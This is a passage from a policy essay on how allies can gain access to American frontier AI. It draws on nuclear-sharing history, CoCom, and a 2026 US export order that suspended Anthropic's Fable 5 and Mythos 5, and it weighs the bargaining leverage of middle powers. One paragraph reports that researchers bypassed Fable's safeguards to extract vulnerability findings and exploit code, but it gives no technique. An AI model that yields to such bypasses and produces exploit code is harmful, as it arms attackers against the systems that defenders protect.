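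Britain used its bomb to regain access to the American programme, while China became the Soviet Union's rival and fought it on their border in 1969. Withdrawing nuclear help therefore does not break an alliance by itself. The British and Americans still feared the same enemy and agreed on most things. Mao already disputed Khrushchev's right to lead the communist world and opposed his wish for better relations with the West, so the broken Soviet promise confirmed an existing distrust.

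### The cases compared

| Arrangement | Legal form | What was shared | Who could stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Secret executive agreement | Research, and a British veto over use | Congress, by passing a law | Exchange ended in 1946; Britain built a bomb |
| US–British agreement, 1958 | Public agreement under an act of Congress | Weapon designs, parts and materials | Congress at the start; the president by withholding approvals | Still in force |
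| Dual control, from 1958 | Agreements with individual allies | Missiles, aircraft and training, but not custody of warheads | Either side could block use; Washington could remove the weapons | Continues for aircraft in some countries |
| Multilateral Force, 1960–65 | Proposal only | Part-ownership of ships and missiles | Washington, by vetoing any launch | Never created |
| Nuclear Planning Group, 1966 | Decision of NATO ministers | Information and a part in planning | The United States kept the decision to fire | Still meets |
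| Soviet–Chinese accord, 1957 | Secret agreement between governments | Plants and training; the promised bomb never came | Soviet leaders, by letter | China built a bomb; the alliance collapsed |

Both secret agreements failed within a few years, while the public agreement that went before Congress has lasted since 1958. Its legal form probably helped, because it involved Congress in the commitment. But friendly governments can also get an agreement through a legislature more easily, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of legal form from that of good relations.

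The United States was willing to share nuclear knowledge with one trusted ally and to consult many others. It never gave an ally a lasting veto over its arsenal, except over the weapons carried by that ally's own missiles and aircraft. Allies who ask Washington for a binding say over how it uses a decisive technology are asking for a power that Britain held for less than five years.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

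*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to this history for guidance on AI. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software, that it develops very fast, that private companies lead it and that governments would struggle to verify limits on it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still provide useful concepts and warnings about what will not work. That defence is reasonable for the lesson about secret executive promises, which depends on how the American government works and little on nuclear technology. The differences matter more for lessons about what allies would share and how.

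Private companies build the leading AI models. The 1946 act made the US government the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity, so the government could supply what a president promised to share. A president who promises an ally access to AI needs a company to provide it. But AI companies want foreign customers, so unlike anyone in 1946, they have a commercial reason to oppose a cutoff.

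Allies also have to use AI themselves to get most of its benefits, because many of its uses are civilian. American nuclear weapons protected West Germany even though it owned none, but a German hospital gets little benefit from a model it cannot use. Shared protection made it easier for most of NATO to go without the bomb, but it would work for only a few uses of AI, such as defending an ally's computer networks. Cutting an ally off from AI is also more disruptive, because its businesses and public services may use the technology every day.

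AI models are much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Fuchs gave Moscow bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build the plants that made plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine attempts to control AI through hardware. A promise not to pass the technology to third parties, like those in the 1943 and 1958 texts, would therefore matter more for AI and be harder to enforce.

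An AI company can avoid this problem in a way nuclear scientists could not, by letting an ally use a model on American servers without handing over the weights. This resembles dual control, since the ally decides what to ask of the model and the Americans can switch it off. It protects the secret but leaves the ally as exposed to withdrawal as Turkey was in 1962.

Speed may be the largest difference between the nuclear and AI cases. The United States took twelve years to resume sharing weapon designs with Britain, and Britain spent nearly six of them building its first bomb. An ally that lost access to American models could switch to an open-weight one long before Congress changed a law, though even a lag of a few months could be a serious disadvantage if AI research speeds up.

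Nuclear tests also showed clearly who had succeeded. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but there will probably be no equivalent signal when a country develops superintelligent AI. This makes the 1958 rule hard to copy. Congress could see that Britain had made "substantial progress" because Britain had exploded hydrogen bombs. A similar law for AI would need another way to decide which allies qualified, and AI models' scores on public tests are too easy to game.

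## Who may use American AI: access controls among allies

The McMahon Act restricted what Americans could share. Export controls can reach further, because a government can also use them to try to control what companies in allied countries sell or use. The United States did this by agreement for four decades during the Cold War, and in 1982 it tried for a few months to impose such controls by decree. Both episodes help in judging Washington's use of export-control law in June 2026 to decide who could use two American AI models.

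### CoCom: control by agreement

In 1949 the United States and several Western European governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan and most NATO members joined. The committee met in Paris, was not based on a treaty, and kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. Each government enforced the lists on its own companies.

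Members had to agree unanimously to add an item to a list or to let an ally sell an item already on it. An ally could therefore stop Washington from widening the embargo, but Washington could block an ally's request for an exception. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer apply stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. Most other members followed, while the United States kept its own embargo on China. The committee survived because it tolerated disagreements like this, but that left its controls looser than Washington wanted.

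Enforcement was the weak point. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could help make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the machines' electronic controllers. Neither the Japanese nor the Norwegian government had approved the sale. In 1988 the US Congress restricted both companies' business with the United States.

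CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had gone. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each member to decide on its own exports.

### The 1982 pipeline dispute: control by decree

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences. European companies had already signed contracts, and several were building turbines around parts designed by General Electric.

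The allies refused to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors. Britain forbade several companies on its territory to obey the American order, and a Dutch court held that the order did not excuse an American-owned Dutch company from its contract. Washington penalised companies that shipped equipment, but Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France immediately denied joining any such agreement.

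Reagan may still have gained something, since CoCom tightened its rules on computers in 1984. But the decree failed in its immediate aim, and the pipeline opened that year. The allies could defeat the decree because the factories, workers and finished turbines were in Europe, where their own governments had final authority.

An ally cannot respond this way when Washington restricts an AI model that runs on an American company's servers. The French government could order a factory to ship a compressor, but it cannot order the operator of a data centre in Virginia to process a French hospital's requests.

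### From ranked countries to Pax Silica

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, had nearly free access. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes had almost none. Most other countries faced caps. These included Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, so the rule placed NATO members in two different tiers.

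The rule would also have created a control category for the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and said it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Poland had good reason to welcome the repeal, but the published ranking had at least let governments see where they stood and argue for a higher place, and nothing comparable replaced it.

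The new administration preferred to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting packages of American chips, data centres, models and applications, so that other countries would build on American technology before China could supply them. This gives allies more technology to use, but a country that buys every layer from one supplier also has more to lose if it is cut off, because it has no substitutes of its own.

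Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the supply chain behind AI, including chips, critical minerals, energy and computing infrastructure. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were the first to sign its declaration. According to Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, Pax Silica had 24 signatories by June 2026, when the European Union also joined after resolving disagreements with France.

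The declaration is a statement of shared aims, not a treaty, and signing it gave no member a right to use American models. The June order barred users from Britain and Japan, both founding signatories, on the same terms as users from anywhere else. The European Union joined while that order was in force. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes an executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere as saying that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

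### The June order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards to stop it helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

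Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report published in News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

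Researchers at Amazon raised the concern after finding a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with access to those models could check the comparison.

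G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, from 15 to 17 June. Allied representatives raised the cutoff with Lutnick at the opening dinner, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. On the last day, President Macron said he expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). The leaders promised closer coordination on frontier AI but no exemption, and Trump also turned down Britain's separate request for one.

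The first relief went to American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to those on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees. He called them "trusted partners", the name of a scheme that allied governments had discussed at Evian, but the list did not include those governments. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that he could change the list "at any time". Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

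On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day, with a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing.

The order therefore ended through a bargain between the US government and an American company. Allied pressure may have helped, but none of the published terms mentions allies. There is little sign that Washington meant to coerce them, since it is not known to have asked them for anything in return for restoring Fable. They lost access because the order covered all foreigners. Even without any intent to coerce, an ally can lose a service through a dispute it has no part in.

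### Who had access, and on what basis

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General release | Selected Glasswing partners | Company's decision |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Licence required for every foreign national; company shut both models down |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations and their foreign employees | Exemption for the organisations listed in Lutnick's letter |
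| From 1 July | Worldwide | American organisations; Anthropic still negotiating for partners abroad | No licence required; government influence over the partner list |

Britain had the best position of any ally. Its institute tested Fable before release, and Britain was among the few countries that could evaluate an earlier Mythos model. This helped it understand the models but did not protect it when the order came. On 1 July the European Union still had no access to Mythos and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cyber defence, while it negotiated with Anthropic. An official of the United Arab Emirates asked for strategic partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

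The legal basis for the June order was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. He cited a regulation on military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

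Under American law, a disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export only if it releases controlled technology. Someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that users might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. But under the department's own rules, theoretical access to technology is not a release, and giving a foreigner in the United States ordinary compiled software is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

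The order, a letter to one company, reversed a recent promise of easier trade with Britain and Australia. In 2024 the Commerce Department had removed most licence requirements on exports to both countries, partly to support AUKUS, their defence partnership with the United States.

After 30 June, allies could receive Mythos 5 without an export licence, but the government still influenced who got it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but two people told CNBC that the government was dictating access. Companies had reason to cooperate either way. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew about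 the "tools at our disposal" to limit their models (S&P Global, 2026).

Exclusion from an informal partner list is harder for an ally to challenge than the June order was. A licence requirement has a legal text and a date, but an ally left off such a list may not learn whether the company or the government made the decision.

### The case for American control

Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind stronger safeguards. A small bypass can therefore be more serious than the harmless example that revealed it suggests, because the next bypass may expose abilities no other model has. If officials think that has happened, they need to act within hours. Consulting dozens of governments first would take time and let many more people know that a bypass existed. The administration also believed that Anthropic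 had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. Kessler testified that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from a competitor.

Wider access also gives China more ways to obtain the technology. Lutnick's 26 June letter mentioned "diversion risks", the risk that an approved user might pass the model's abilities to someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation with access has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year and that the leaks are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Adding 150 more raises it to about 87%, and Anthropic had planned to add roughly that many, in more than 15 countries. The Soviet spies in Britain's nuclear programme showed that secrets can leak through a friendly government.

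Americans also took most of the financial risk of building these models. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". An ally that regulates American companies and invests little itself can look like a free rider. The administration could reasonably ask such an ally for minerals, money or help with chip controls in return for early access.

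The security argument is the strongest of these, though the evidence for using it in June was weak. If Kimi could reproduce what Amazon found, cutting off Japan did not keep the technique from China. The argument about leaks fits Mythos better than Fable, which hundreds of millions of people could use at launch. A company can cancel a stolen password but not a stolen copy of the weights, and a thief would normally take the weights from the company's own servers, however few allies have accounts.

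The need to earn a return on investment is a better reason to charge allies for American AI than to cut them off. The investors are mostly private, and they earn nothing from a customer who cannot use the product. At Evian, Macron argued that American companies could lose value if Washington restricted their best models to the United States.

### The case for allied access

Allied countries run much of the same software as the United States, and attackers look for the same flaws in it. If American defenders have a model that finds these flaws months before allied defenders do, attackers will have better targets abroad. American forces would suffer too, because they depend on European ports, railways and electricity. The case for sharing such models early is stronger because China's open-weight models catch up within months. A head start is valuable only if defenders use it to repair systems,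 and the company that owns a German power station's control software cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, holds a similar view, that allies can benefit from the same capabilities as adversaries if they move first (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*).

Allied diplomats at the G7 also argued that exchanging innovations among trusted partners would help keep China from catching up with American and European technology, according to The National (2026). An American refusal to share could help China catch up by giving allied companies a reason to adopt Chinese models.

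A sudden cutoff of even 18 days disrupts organisations that depend on a model. A company that has built its customer service or coding around the model has to switch to another, test it and perhaps switch back. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have relied on it heavily, and Anthropic's older models still worked. The same order against a model that ministries had used for a year would have done far more damage. That prospect explains why Europeans talked about an American "kill switch", a fear that *AI showdown at G7* (Whiting, 2026) describes.

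The allies' strongest complaint is about how Washington acted. Britain had contributed experts to the safety testing, but its citizens lost access along with Russia's, without warning or explanation. Even an ally that accepts that a model is dangerous can object to learning of the decision from a company's website.

The two models call for different access rules. Fable was a commercial product with widely available substitutes, so Washington had little to gain by excluding allies from it. Mythos could do unusual damage if misused, so selective access with security checks made sense. The dispute over Mythos is about who selects the users and whether a hospital network in Lyon can qualify on the same terms as one in Ohio.

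### What changed by December

By early December, the G7's "trusted partners" idea had apparently not become an agreement with a published list of members and their rights. NATO was an unpromising place to negotiate one because Washington could block any decision there. Before the alliance's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc reported that AI access would be a background concern at the meeting but barely feature in the official programme.

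Computing power has been a problem even within AUKUS, which might seem a better route because it has only three members and advanced technology is one of its main purposes. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, connecting the Energy Department's supercomputers into a platform for AI research. By December, 24 organisations had agreed to collaborate on it, all of them American. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) pointed out in March that the order gives American companies a detailed legal route to the machines, but gives foreign partners only a sentence about collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

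Sofi considers the omission deliberate. An administrative explanation is also plausible, because AUKUS is a defence partnership and the supercomputers belong to the Energy Department. Computing time also differs from access to a finished model, because any hour an Australian laboratory uses is unavailable to American ones. Australia and Britain need the machines for tasks such as training models on submarine sonar data. Their alternatives are not due until 2027, when Britain plans to have a comparable supercomputer and Amazon is due to finish Australia's top-secret cloud.

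Sofi proposes giving the two allies agreements like those for American companies, with advance approval for agreed defence projects and allied ownership of models trained on allied data. The scheme would face serious practical obstacles. For example, the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so every researcher needs vetting twice.

Allies received at least one warning about what unreleased American models could do. During the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. The matter stayed secret for months. On 2 December the National Security Agency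 (NSA), the American codebreaking and signals intelligence agency, publicly warned of discoveries affecting some encryption already in use.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the following day that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) does not report when it was told. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was valid, declined to identify the affected algorithms, and referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. The European Commission said within a day that it shared the American concerns, and German authorities did not rule out bringing forward their deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026).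 It is unclear whether Washington had warned either of them in advance.

Britain fared better here than in June, probably because British and American signals intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the 1940s. They already had cleared staff, secure lines and a habit of calling each other that the Commerce Department lacked. But sharing a warning also gives away less than sharing a capability, and a British network that an enemy can read directly endangers American secrets. The episode is therefore only modest evidence that Britain would get early access to the models themselves.

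VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the government now makes some decisions about access before a model is announced. Allies could see what they lost in June, but they may not know about these models.

### The missing safeguards

An ally that depends on American AI has no assurance that Washington will give it notice of restrictions, consult it, explain its reasons, hear an appeal or keep the service running. Washington could do all five and still keep its power to stop a dangerous model, although some would be harder than others.

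Giving notice is difficult in an emergency, because warning every user gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. Allied governments are a much smaller audience, and the Commerce Department could tell a designated official in each allied capital when it sends a letter, or a few hours before, so that ministries can prepare. For a slower concern, such as a gradual rise in a model's abilities, a few weeks' notice would probably not be dangerous.

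Consultation would have to begin inside the US government. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval. The government could therefore issue an order affecting every American ally without the State Department's approval. Requiring the State Department to give its view within a day would be a small reform, much easier than recreating CoCom. A committee that had to agree unanimously would probably be too slow to respond to software flaws, though it could set general standards in advance.

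Allies would also need reasons they can test. In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Allies would want to know much the same things. Officials could share classified answers with allied experts who hold the right clearances. A common scale for scoring bypasses would also help. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The companies have an interest in mild scores, so governments would have to do some of the scoring.

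American law is weakest on appeals. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of government agencies, so challengers must argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, did so on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether they were legal. A foreign government would have even less chance of getting a useful ruling in that time.

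In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with legal power to order remedies short of a shutdown. He also wants a path towards mutual recognition with allies, so that the United States and Britain, for example, could accept each other's evaluations. This would give Britain's testing institute some of the influence it lacked in June. It would not help allies with no comparable institute, and a president determined to act alone could still look for another law to act under.

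Continuity of service may be the most valuable safeguard for ordinary users and the easiest to grant. The government could block new customers but let existing ones in allied countries keep using their current version, unless that version is itself the danger. Even 90 days of continued access would help a great deal, because by then an ally could often switch to an open-weight model about as good as the one it was losing. Cyber defenders would need longer, because open models lag further behind in cybersecurity.

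Lutnick's letters could not provide such a guarantee, because he reserved the right to revise their terms whenever circumstances changed. A hospital or defence ministry planning several years ahead would need the guarantee written into an act of Congress, or into a public agreement that Congress had reviewed, as it reviewed the nuclear agreement with Britain in 1958.

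## What weaker allies can bargain with

Washington has little reason to guarantee an ally continued access to American AI unless the ally can offer something valuable or make refusal damaging to American interests. The ally's influence depends on what it can withhold from the United States and how well it could do alone.

### How dependence becomes influence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person or group. One side's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. The weaker side's dependence grows with how much it wants what the stronger side controls, and shrinks if it can get the same thing elsewhere. The weaker side can reduce the imbalance by wanting less, finding other sources, making itself more valuable to the stronger side, or forming a coalition that closes off the stronger side's alternatives.

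Emerson worked mainly from research on small groups, but bargaining theory leads to similar conclusions. Suppose an ally and the United States together gain 20 a year by cooperating on AI (the numbers are invented). Alone, the ally would gain 4 and the United States 10, so cooperation adds 6. If they split the 6 evenly, the ally gets 7 and the United States 13. The table shows how three changes would affect this result.

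| Situation | Total together | Ally alone | US alone | Ally's share | US share | What each loses in a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Ally builds a fallback | 20 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| Ally can withhold something vital | 20 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Ally uses AI more widely | 26 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 6 |

A fallback and a threat both raise the ally's share to 9, but if talks fail, an ally with a fallback still has 8, while one that relied on a threat has only 4. But a fallback also leaves both sides with little to lose from a split, so a minor quarrel could end the partnership.

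### How the Delian League's members lost their leverage

Allies can give up their bargaining power gradually, for reasons that seem sensible at the time. This happened in the Delian League, the alliance Athens led against Persia from 478 BC. Its members contributed either warships or money. Blackman (1969), in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, concludes that a fairly large number began with ships and switched to money over time.

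Thucydides blames the allies for their own weakness against Athens. Most preferred to pay Athens rather than send their citizens to serve far from home. Athens spent the payments on its own navy, and when cities later revolted, they had neither the resources nor the experience to fight.

Paying may also have been cheaper. Blackman thinks the league counted one warship as equal to one talent of silver, roughly what a ship then cost to build. Building costs probably rose later in the century, so if the league kept the old rate, supplying ships grew more expensive relative to paying. Each city could reasonably decide to pay instead, but the combined payments funded a fleet that could coerce any of them.

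Naxos was the first member to try to leave the Delian League, in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it until it gave in. Thasos revolted in 465 BC in a dispute over markets and a mine on the mainland opposite the island. The Athenians defeated its fleet and besieged the city. Thasos appealed to Sparta, which secretly promised to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt kept the Spartans at home. Thasos surrendered in the third year of the siege. According to Thucydides, it had to pull down its walls, hand over its ships, pay tribute and give up the mine.

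Keeping some of its own ships was not enough to save Thasos, which fought alone against a navy that other members had helped to pay for. In a speech Thucydides reports, the Mytilenean ambassadors later blamed the allies' failure to unite.

Around 454 BC Athens moved the league's treasury from the island of Delos to its own city. Critics of the Athenian leader Pericles objected when he spent allied money on temples. In *Life of Pericles*, Plutarch has him reply that the allies supplied no horses, ships or soldiers, "but money simply", and that Athens owed them no account of the money as long as it kept the Persians away. Plutarch wrote about five centuries later, so these may not be Pericles' words. But the argument treats the allies like a supplier's customers, who pay for a service and get no say in how the supplier spends the money.

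Allies that buy all their AI from American companies are in a somewhat similar position. Their payments help finance the next American model, and their own engineers get less practice building one. The comparison is far from exact, since these allies can stop paying without being besieged, and many can switch to open-weight models.

### What allies could withhold

The main allied and partner suppliers differ greatly in how fast they could hurt the United States and how much they would suffer in return. The timings in the table are rough judgements and assume American data centres keep running on the chips they already have.

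| Source of leverage | Main holders | When the US would feel it | Ways round it | Cost of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, with German optics | Months if servicing stopped; longer if only new sales did | Almost none for the most advanced chips | Very high: the machines need American parts |
| Chip making | Taiwan | Weeks to months | Plants in the US and South Korea, which have too little capacity | Extreme: Taiwan relies on American military support |
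| Memory chips | South Korea | Months | More production by the American company Micron, which takes years | High: tariffs and pressure on defence ties |
| Talent | Britain, Canada, France and others | Years | Better pay and easier visas | Low, but democracies can hardly stop people leaving |
| Data | Japan and Germany for factories; Britain for health | Years | Data from elsewhere or from simulations | Moderate |
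| Energy and sites | Canada, the Nordic countries, the Gulf states | At once for running data centres; years for planned ones | Building in the US or another host country | High if the host needs American chips |
| Markets | European Union, Japan | Months | Sales to other customers | High: tariffs, and users lose the service too |
| Regulation | European Union | Years for new rules | Extra paperwork for Europe, or keeping a model out of it | High: tariffs |

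Taiwan and South Korea could do damage fastest, but they also depend most on American protection. Their factories are probably more useful as a reason for Washington to defend them than as a threat against it.

Energy may be more useful in a negotiation because an ally can offer it rather than withhold it. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House by Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), suggests that energy could be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and may give middle powers their greatest potential leverage. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. He thinks a country that can deliver a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years could ask an AI company for equal access to its models in return. A company cannot promise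 to defy an export order like the one in June, but with billions of dollars invested in the host country, it would have a strong reason to lobby against one.

Talent is hard for weaker allies to keep. The United States and China employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers, according to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026). Britain let Google buy the London AI company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, which Chatham House calls a major strategic loss. That judgement relies on hindsight, and DeepMind might have achieved much less without Google's money and computers.

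Brookings describes federated training, in which companies improve a shared model without moving their raw data out of their factories. A Japanese manufacturer could therefore help train a model for robots without giving its records to an American company or a domestic competitor.

Europe's market seems to give it strong bargaining power. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, according to Brookings, although most of that money has nothing to do with AI. Britain alone has much less bargaining power. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, estimates that Britain accounts for about 3% of global demand for cloud computing. Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80% of British cloud revenue, and fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Both companies know that most of their British customers could not leave quickly.

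Regulation gives the EU some influence over how companies build and sell models, but few other middle powers have comparable rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

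It is also unclear whether companies will follow EU rules worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that companies need not, because they can sell the same model everywhere and add documents for European customers. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by market. Even if the second argument is right, regulation is an awkward way to secure access, because a company that dislikes the rules can keep its model out of Europe.

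### Testing the strongest chokepoint

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If any ally can use a chokepoint against Washington, the Netherlands should be able to. Dylan tested this in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024, when the United States wanted ASML to stop selling some older but still advanced machines to China.

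The Dutch appeared to win concessions from the United States over exports of chipmaking equipment to China. In October 2022 Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, which American officials described as a "down payment" on allied cooperation. The Dutch government announced its own controls in June 2023 but let ASML keep shipping under licence for months. Sales to China rose from 14% of the company's total in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

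The United States could have claimed authority over the Dutch machines from the start, under a rule covering foreign products made with American technology, which one former official called a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked in interviews why Washington had held back, most of the American officials stressed the value of the alliance. Some also worried that companies would design American parts out of their machines. None mentioned Dutch retaliation, which suggests that fear of it had little to do with the decision.

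These officials worried more that allies might learn to manage without American technology than that they might withhold their own. This suggests that having a credible alternative can give allies influence in Washington even if none of them makes a threat.

The Netherlands was in a weak position to make threats because ASML depends on the United States. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the most advanced machines, and the company relies on American chips and design software. As Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* points out, ASML's largest customer is Taiwan's TSMC, so a Dutch cutoff would hurt Taiwan before it hurt California.

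Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, would lose more from a cutoff, and could not force the middle power to back down by retaliating elsewhere. China came much closer to meeting these conditions when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, in April and October 2025 (Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats 2026). Within weeks of the October controls, the two governments agreed to a truce, and Washington suspended a new export rule aimed at subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China does not rely on American troops or intelligence, so it could withstand much more pressure than the Netherlands.

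The ASML case is limited evidence. Former officials may not want to admit that a small ally worried them, and the Dutch never actually threatened to cut off the United States. The Biden administration also valued alliances more than its successor does, so any American restraint that came from goodwill may not last. Congress has considered going further. Under a bill called the MATCH Act, foreign companies could lose their American parts, software or customers if they did not follow restrictions on business with China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* (2026).

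### Why a group can threaten more than one state

Competitors can often replace a state that acts alone. Suppose three allies each make a third of a component that the United States needs, and each could raise its output by 40%. If one stops supplying and the others raise their output, the United States loses only 7% of its supply. If two stop, it loses 53%, and if all three stop, it loses everything. Together, the three allies can threaten a loss 15 times as large as one ally can alone.

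A group is also harder to punish. Washington can put tariffs on one country at little cost to American consumers, but tariffs on Japan, South Korea and the whole EU would raise many more prices at home and push all of them to cooperate against Washington. But each supplier in a group has a reason to keep selling when the others stop, because it would gain their customers and Washington's gratitude. Members would need to agree in advance on how to compensate whichever loses most.

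Europe has not yet shown that it can act together on export controls. Tech Policy Press notes that the argument that ASML gives Europe leverage assumes a united policy. The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, and Dutch jobs and tax revenue are at risk in any dispute.

Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Sim and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep such leverage within allied coalitions and use it to deter pressure, not in everyday disputes. That seems sensible, though a threat that nobody ever carries out may not deter much.

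### Strategies for middle powers

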